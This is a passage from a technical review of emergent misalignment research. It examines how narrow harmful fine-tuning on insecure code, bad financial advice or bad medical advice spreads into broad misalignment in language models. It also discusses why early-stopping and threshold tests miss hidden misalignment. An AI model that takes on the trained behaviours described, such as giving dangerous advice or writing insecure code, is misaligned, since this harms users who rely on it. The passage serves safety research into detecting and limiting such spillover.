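Schreiber and Goldstein call a checkpoint safe if the gap between the insecure and secure copies has a p-value of at least 0.05. This treats a failure to detect misalignment as evidence that there is none, and their own results show how misleading that can be:

| Model | Seed | Gap | p-value | Counted as misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 100 | 1.34 | 0.205 | No |
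| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 1.02 | < 0.001 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100 | 0.99 | 0.051 | No |

The largest of these gaps counts as no misalignment. Its p-value implies a standard error of about 1.06 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to 3.4 points. That interval includes both zero and the 2.29 points that the same model showed with the other seed.

The search rule adds to the problem because one noisy result could place the onset too late. The researchers worked backwards from the end of training and took the latest checkpoint without a significant gap. In two of the TruthfulQA cases, the last safe checkpoint was step 40 of 43. A slowly growing effect that happened to cross the threshold is a more likely explanation than a sudden loss of truthfulness in the last three steps.

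A further experiment shows that at least one seemingly safe checkpoint was not harmless. Schreiber and Goldstein gave the early-stopped models system prompts that encouraged malicious, evil or insecure behaviour. Early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned completions 43% to 48% of the time, close to the fully trained model (52% to 53%) and well above the copy trained on secure code (21% to 27%). Much of the spillover in this model had apparently formed before training was stopped, but the standard test missed it.

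DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a better result. Under the "evil" prompt, 45% of the early-stopped model's completions were misaligned, compared with 36% for the secure copy and 74% for the fully trained model.

This explanation therefore has support in some models, but it can't account for the whole pattern. In DeepSeek-V3.1 with seed 100, the gap stayed near zero until step 8 and then widened sharply, so misalignment grew mainly after the model had learned most of the task. A better rule would set a maximum acceptable gap in advance, such as 0.3 points, and call a checkpoint safe only if the gap's whole confidence interval lay below that maximum.

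### Different data and models

The two studies also never trained the same model on the same data. One used mainly insecure code and found the clearest separation in a model with 671 billion parameters. The other tested its schedules on a model with 32 billion parameters, trained on financial advice. Early stopping may work less well with advice data because it resembles the misalignment tests more closely than code does. The medical runs give some support to this explanation, but it remains conjectural because the measure changed.

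Small differences between datasets can also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost at once, but much of that effect came from a difference in response length. Once the researchers equalised the lengths, models could become misaligned and realigned repeatedly. Nobody has shown that a similar artefact affects the two studies here, but the possibility makes a comparison across datasets harder to trust.

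The answer depends on what "equal learning" means. Zhang and colleagues found about equal misalignment at equal loss, but within a single DeepSeek run, misalignment ranged from undetectable to severe at equal task scores. Under either definition, a developer who needs only the task score can benefit from stopping early. The most direct test would be to train one model on insecure code and on financial advice, save checkpoints under several schedules, and record held-out task behaviour, loss and misalignment at each checkpoint.

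### Does misalignment rise with model size?

Comparisons between models have the same problem, because a larger model may change more outside the narrow task only because it learned that task better. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between model size and the alignment gap after training on insecure code, and 0.90 after medical training. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation with size in EMERGE, with a rank correlation of −0.12 between size and average shift in their eight models.

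Part of the disagreement comes from the range of sizes. EMERGE stops at 70 billion parameters, while Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that models above 200 billion drive their correlation. They also warn that 13 models are too few to separate the effect of size from that of model family. Models of equal size differed a lot. Averaged over two seeds, the gap was 1.5 points for Llama-3.1-70B and about zero for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and 3.7 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 1.8 for its base version.

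Neither study measured on a common scale how well each model had learned its narrow task. Schreiber and Goldstein's formula defines task progress as a share of each model's own final change, so every model ends at 100%, whether its rate of insecure code rose from 5% to 90% or from 5% to 15%. The researchers also chose a separate learning rate for each model. If the largest models learned to write insecure code more reliably, some of the correlation with size would reflect the strength of the fine-tuning.

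Domingues and colleagues used the same learning rate for every model, but this doesn't guarantee equal learning either. Their only checks of learning are for hallucination and sycophancy. Leaving out the two models that failed both checks changes the rank correlation with size from −0.12 to 0.26. With so few models, neither figure is distinguishable from zero, but the change of sign shows how much poorly trained models can affect the comparison.

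The checks allow one rough comparison within a family, between Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B. The larger model learned more on both checks, yet its average off-target shift was smaller (0.197 against 0.236). On these figures it was more selective, the opposite of what we would expect from the correlation with size. The evidence is weak because the checks are so coarse.

Askin and colleagues show how to make such a comparison more convincing. In their experiments with an artificial language, misalignment spread to other topics more when a model was misaligned on a task it had already mastered than on one it had learned poorly. The model might also have been easier to misalign on mastered tasks, so the researchers divided its misalignment on other topics by its misalignment on the trained topic. This weakened the relation but did not remove it, so stronger learning of the trained misalignment explains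 only part of the relation.

In another experiment, they varied the share of misaligned examples in the model's original training data from 32.5% to 100%. For the hardest task, this increased the rate of misalignment on other topics after later fine-tuning from 7% to about 15%. As a fraction of the rate on the trained combination of topic and task, that is a rise from 20% to 37%. These figures imply that misalignment on the trained combination rose only from about 35% to 41%, so the experiment is good evidence of a difference in selectivity, at least in a small artificial model.

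### A model that barely changed

In EMERGE, Qwen3.8-27B had an average shift of only 0.001. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from 13.5% to 13.7% over 13 harmful datasets. This would be almost perfect selectivity if the model had learned the harmful behaviour in each dataset, but if it hadn't, there was no trained behaviour to spread and the result is not evidence about selectivity.

The two checks favour the second reading. Qwen3.8-27B's hallucination shift was 0.000 after training on hallucination, and its sycophancy shift was −0.001 after training on sycophancy. On the hallucination check, six of the other seven models had shifts between 0.479 and 0.995. Qwen3.8-27B also showed almost no change in ability, coherence or refusals, although fine-tuning usually causes some drift. A selective fine-tune should change the target behaviour and leave other behaviour alone, but here hardly anything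 changed.

Domingues and colleagues consider a training failure unlikely because the adapters converged and remained active during evaluation. Neither fact shows that the model had learned to behave differently, since loss can settle at a high value and an active adapter can have a negligible effect on the answers. The researchers also switched off step-by-step reasoning for all models, so reasoning is unlikely to have hidden a shift in behaviour.

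Their suggested explanation is the model's architecture. Only 16 of its 64 layers use full attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier tokens. The other 48 use a different mechanism, which the adapter did not modify. However, the adapter did modify the feed-forward network in all 64 layers. Much smaller adapters have produced broad misalignment in other models, so the architectural explanation is plausible but unproven.

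The checks do not fully rule out the selective reading. A model that had learned to hallucinate only on the subjects in its training data would score zero because of EMERGE's subject filter, just like a model that had learned nothing. That would be unusually narrow learning, since the hallucination dataset covers 14 named subjects and most of the other models generalised the behaviour to new questions.

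Held-out questions on the trained subjects would distinguish the two cases. If Qwen3.8-27B invented facts only on those subjects, it would be the most selective model in the benchmark. If it answered the questions correctly, the next step would be to raise the learning rate or extend the adapter to the remaining layers until the target behaviour appeared, before measuring the spillover.

Gemma-4-31B also scored close to zero on both checks, but its rate of deception rose, so its training clearly had some effect. The model may have learned other datasets better than the two the researchers checked. Its low average shift is therefore weak evidence of selectivity. Checking each of the other 11 datasets would show whether the model learned what they taught.

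## Does learning the target make some spillover unavoidable?

A fine-tune that teaches nothing can avoid spillover completely, but it is less clear whether one that teaches its target thoroughly can. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training on a few examples must change a model's outputs elsewhere. But in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found that a model can learn a narrow harmful task without becoming broadly misaligned.

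### A lower limit on spillover

Awasthi and colleagues define spillover loss as half the average squared change in output over a set of off-target inputs x:

Spill = ½ · average of (f_new(x) − f_old(x))².

This counts every change in output, harmful or not, whereas a misalignment rate counts only answers that cross a threshold.

The argument is easiest to follow in a linear model, whose output is w · x, the sum of the input's numbers multiplied by the weights. Let Δ be the change in the weights and r the list of output changes that the training examples demand (the edit). The limit follows in four steps:

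1. To fit the examples, the weights must satisfy XΔ = r, where the rows of the matrix X are the training inputs.
2. X can stretch a weight change by at most a factor σ, its largest singular value. The length of Δ is therefore at least |r|/σ.
3. Each step of gradient descent adds some combination of the training inputs to the weights, so Δ stays within the directions that those inputs span.
4. Take every direction v of length 1 in that span, and calculate the average of (v · x)² over the off-target inputs. The smallest of these averages is γ², and γ is the overlap. A weight change of length |Δ| therefore causes a spillover loss of at least ½γ²|Δ|².

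Combining steps 2 and 4 gives

Spill ≥ ½ (γ|r| / σ)².

Fitting the edit forces a minimum weight change, and overlap turns that change into spillover. (The manuscript omits the ½ at this point, although its definition of spillover loss includes it.)

Suppose a model has two weights and one training input, (3, 4), whose output should rise by 10. The input has length 5, so the weights must move by at least 10/5 = 2. Gradient descent finds exactly this smallest change, (1.2, 1.6), since 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10. The spillover depends on the off-target input:

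| Off-target input | Overlap γ | Change in output | Spillover loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| (0, 1) | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.28 |
| (0, 5) | 4 | 8 | 32 |

With one training example, the limit is exact. For the input (0, 1), it is ½ × (0.8 × 10/5)² = 1.28. The input (4, −3) is at right angles to the training input, so its output doesn't change. The last row shows that overlap depends on the off-target input's length as well as its direction.

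### Dividing by the squared edit

If the output for (3, 4) had to rise by 20 instead of 10, the weight change would double and every spillover loss in the table would quadruple. Dividing the limit by the squared edit removes this effect of strength:

Spill / |r|² ≥ ½ (γ/σ)².

The right-hand side doesn't contain the size of the edit. It measures selectivity in this model because it gives the least spillover possible for an edit of a given size. In the earlier notation, the edit of 10 has a T of 10 and, for the input (0, 1), an O of 1.6. T/O is therefore 6.25, and it is the same for an edit of any size. In a linear model, then, T and O are proportional, as a selectivity ratio requires.

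Even here, the ratio holds only for completed edits. Suppose the training inputs are (3, 0) and (0, 1), both outputs should rise by 3, and the off-target input is (0, 2). Gradient descent learns the first example nine times as fast as the second, because the speed is proportional to the squared length of the input. When it has learned 90% of the first edit, it has learned only 23% of the second. The average on-target change (T) is then 1.69 and the off-target change (O) is 1.35, so T/O is 1.25. At the end of training, T is 3 and O is 6, so T/O is 0.5. Checkpoints from one run can therefore differ in selectivity even in a model this simple.

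### How far the result extends

For non-linear models, Awasthi and colleagues replace each input with a list of sensitivities, which measure how much the output changes when each weight changes slightly. They prove a limit of the same form, with an unspecified constant in place of ½. The proof shows that a small enough edit keeps the weights close to their starting values, so the errors from treating the model as linear are smaller than the spillover.

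The smaller the overlap γ is, the smaller the edit has to be for the theorem to apply, and at γ = 0 the theorem doesn't rule out zero spillover. The theorem also assumes squared loss, whereas language models usually train on the log probability they give each correct token.

The limit weakens as the training set grows, because γ describes the direction with the least off-target effect. If we add a second training input, (4, −3), to the two-weight example and require its output to stay the same, gradient descent still ends with the weight change (1.2, 1.6), and the output for (0, 1) still rises by 1.6. But the training inputs now span every direction, including (1, 0), which has no effect on the output for (0, 1). The overlap and the guaranteed spillover are therefore both 0, although the actual spillover hasn't changed.

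This matters for studies of emergent misalignment. A language model has one output for every token in its vocabulary. With 6,000 training answers and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 600 million outputs to fit even if each answer is only one token long. Most LoRA adapters have fewer trained weights than that, so they can't adjust all of the outputs independently, as the theorem requires. The result may explain the insecure-code experiment, but it doesn't prove that the spillover there was unavoidable.

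Fine-tuning may change the weights too much for a linear approximation to hold. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) note in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* that earlier experiments found linear behaviour in some fine-tunes but not others. To encourage it, they add a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance from the starting weights. Without the penalty, their upper limit on that distance grows in proportion to training time t. With it, the limit grows as (1 − e^(−λt))/λ, which never exceeds 1/λ. A strong penalty keeps the model close to its linear approximation but may prevent it from learning the task well.

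Awasthi and colleagues tested their theory on small artificial models. They generated two groups of inputs, A and B, each concentrated near six directions, and varied how many of these directions the groups shared. After training a model on both groups, they changed the labels of 32 examples from A, fine-tuned on those examples and measured how far the outputs for B moved. As the number of shared directions increased from zero to six, the average squared change rose from 0.0026 to 0.1555 in a linear model and from 0.0062 to 0.1493 in a model with one attention layer.

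Penalising weight movement greatly reduced it in the attention model, but spillover remained large when overlap was high. This supports the claim that small weight changes don't guarantee small side effects. However, the plots for these runs show only movement and spillover, not how much of the edit the penalised models learned, so we can't tell whether the penalty changed their selectivity.

In another experiment, spillover grew as the researchers moved group B farther from the training data. They did this by making its inputs larger, which increases the output change in a linear model, as it does for (0, 5) in the table. This result doesn't contradict the link between distance and harm that Li and colleagues found, because their measure of distance ignores length.

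Zhang and colleagues compared how fine-tuning shifted language models' internal activations on training prompts and on evaluation prompts, and found moderate to high overlap between the two sets of shifts. We would expect this overlap if learning the target and changing other answers used some of the same directions, but it is not a measurement of γ.

### Spillover without initial overlap

Low overlap at the start doesn't guarantee low spillover later. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) approximate the weight change after a short training time t as

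Δ ≈ −t·g + (t²/2)·Hg,

where g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Suppose g has no component in the directions that matter for safe behaviour. The first term then does no harm, but Hg may still point partly in those directions, so training gradually curves towards them.

Movement in the sensitive directions then grows as t². The damage depends on the square of this movement, so it grows as t⁴. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16, compared with 4 if the gradient had overlapped with the sensitive directions from the start. The on-target outputs change roughly in proportion to t at first, so if O measures the size of off-target output changes rather than their squares, O grows roughly as T², and T/O falls as training continues.

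Springer and colleagues call this damage inevitable, but their proof assumes that Hg points partly in the sensitive directions. They didn't test that assumption on language models because doing so required too much computation. They instead tested a simpler score, which measures how much of the final weight change lies in the directions to which safe answers are most sensitive. In two models, one with 1.7 billion parameters and one with 3 billion, the score mostly separated risky datasets from harmless ones after full fine-tuning, but not clearly after LoRA training.

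Their score also mixes selectivity with strength. It grows with the squared length of the weight change, so doubling the change quadruples the score. Dividing the score by this squared length would measure overlap better.

### A narrow solution

Soligo and colleagues looked for weights that would produce only the narrow harmful behaviour. Their early experiments used a 48-layer model and 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. After ordinary training, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

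Mixing good advice on other subjects into the training data did not confine the bad behaviour to medicine. The model became broadly misaligned even when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. The broad misalignment disappeared only when that share fell to about a twelfth, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

A KL penalty worked much better. The researchers generated questions and answers in other domains, such as finance, and penalised the model for departing from its original predictions on them. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. (The penalty that Kaczér and colleagues tested applied to the harmful training examples instead.)

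The narrow model gave bad medical advice at least as often as the ordinary one, so weak training can't explain its lack of general misalignment. At least in this model, learning the narrow task did not make broad misalignment unavoidable.

With weaker penalties, the model sometimes gave no misaligned answers to general questions but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the trained weights. It had learned the general behaviour too weakly for the test to detect. With a stronger penalty, scaling up the weights revealed no broad misalignment. Other researchers could use the same check on a LoRA fine-tune that appears selective.

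### Efficiency and stability

To investigate why ordinary training produces the general solution even when a narrow one exists, Soligo and colleagues compared the efficiency and stability of the two. They used three kinds of trained addition: a single steering vector, a rank-1 LoRA adapter and a rank-32 adapter.

**Efficiency** means reaching a low training loss with a small norm (the overall length of the trained weights). The researchers rescaled each solution to a range of norms and measured its loss on the bad medical advice at each. The general solution usually reached its lowest loss at a smaller norm than the narrow solution did. Its lowest loss was also lower, and because each solution was at its own best norm, a poor choice of scale can't explain the gap.

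One objection is that the narrow solution had to satisfy the KL penalty as well as fit the medical data, and an additional objective would normally make the fit somewhat worse. To test whether the penalty alone was keeping the narrow solution in place, the researchers removed the penalty and continued training. Both the steering vector and the LoRA adapters returned to the general solution.

The team hypothesises that the losses differ because a narrowly misaligned model must identify a question as medical before it gives bad advice, and even rare failures to do so add heavily to the training loss. Suppose a general model gives every bad answer in the training data a probability of 90%. Its loss is −log 0.9, or 0.11. A narrow model gives 95% to the bad answers on 95% of the questions, but only 5% on the rest because it doesn't clearly classify them as medical. Its average probability is slightly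 higher, at 90.5%, but its loss is also higher, at 0.20.

**Stability** is how well a solution withstands random changes to its weights. The researchers replaced the trained weights x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y,

where y is random noise at right angles to x and ε sets the amount of noise. If y is as long as x, the norm stays the same. At ε = 0.6, for example, the new weights contain 80% of the original and 60% of the noise, and 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In all three setups, the narrow solution's loss rose faster as ε increased.

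This controls for norm within each solution but not fully between them. A given ε adds more absolute noise to a solution with a larger norm, and the narrow solutions tended to have larger norms. Some of their apparent fragility may therefore come from their norm. Adding noise of equal absolute length to both kinds of solution would show how much. The return to the general solution after the researchers removed the penalty is stronger evidence of instability because it doesn't depend on how they scaled the noise.

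### Do the two results conflict?

The results are compatible, partly because they come from different measures. A model's outputs can change without any of its answers becoming misaligned. In the early experiments, the narrow solution's KL divergence from the original model was about half the general solution's, on both general and medical questions. The narrow solution therefore still had spillover in the sense that Awasthi and colleagues use.

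The selectivity of the narrow solution also depends heavily on the scale used to measure it. In misalignment rates, ordinary training had a T/O of about 1.5 (60% against 40%), while the narrow model had no measured spillover, so its ratio was infinite. In KL divergence, the penalty roughly halved the change on both medical and general questions, so the ratio stayed about the same. The penalty prevented broad misalignment, but it may not have confined changes in the model's predictions to medical questions any better than ordinary training did.

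The training procedures also differ, because the theorem concerns gradient descent on the target examples alone, whereas training with the KL penalty also uses off-target examples. In the two-weight model, the weight change (3.33, 0) raises the output for (3, 4) by 10, just as (1.2, 1.6) does, but leaves the output for (0, 1) unchanged. Gradient descent on the target example alone would never produce this change, but adding a penalty for changing the output for (0, 1) would lead to it.

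This narrow solution has a norm of 3.33, compared with 2 for the ordinary one, which matches the efficiency result. But the example doesn't reproduce the instability. Both solutions fit the target perfectly, so training wouldn't move away from the narrow one after the penalty was removed. The language model did move away from its narrow solution, plausibly because the general solution had a lower loss.

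For some sets of off-target inputs, no training method can avoid spillover. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both off target and equally common, every weight change that fits the edit has a spillover loss of at least 1. In general, for one training input a and an edit r, the smallest possible spillover loss in a linear model is

r² / (2aᵀK⁻¹a),

where K is the average of xxᵀ over the off-target inputs and must have an inverse. In the example, K is half the identity matrix, so the result is 100 / (2 × 50) = 1. The spillover is avoidable only if the model can learn the target through directions that have no effect on the off-target inputs.

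### Data, model or training method?

The overlap γ depends on the training inputs, the off-target inputs and the starting model's sensitivities. The same examples could overlap with different behaviours in another model, so even in this simple theory, a selectivity ratio depends on the starting model as well as the dataset.

*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* reports that fine-tunes on different narrow harmful tasks changed the weights in similar directions, which suggests that the starting model already has a common route to broad misalignment. Soligo and colleagues also found that different harmful fine-tunes converged on the same internal direction.

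But Li and colleagues found that the direction depends on the format of the data, not only on the model. In a Qwen model, the directions from medical advice and from unpopular aesthetic preferences had a cosine similarity of 0.80, although the subjects have little in common. Rewriting the medical advice as code produced a direction with a similarity of only 0.46 to the original medical one. In Olmo, the directions from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04), and removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

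The training method matters too, since Soligo and colleagues obtained both the general and the narrow solution from the same model and harmful examples. Many methods may affect only strength, though. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reports that task loss and broad ability follow a shared curve under fixed training conditions, and that many methods meant to stabilise training mainly change how fast a model moves along it. It also found that weight changes of similar length can have very different effects on broad ability, which agrees with the theory that direction matters as well as distance.

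A low selectivity ratio from one fine-tune could therefore be due to the data, the model or the method. To attribute it to the data, researchers would have to compare several datasets at equal strength, using the same starting model and method, and then check whether the ranking holds for other models. To attribute it to the method, they would have to compare several methods at equal strength, using the same data and starting model.
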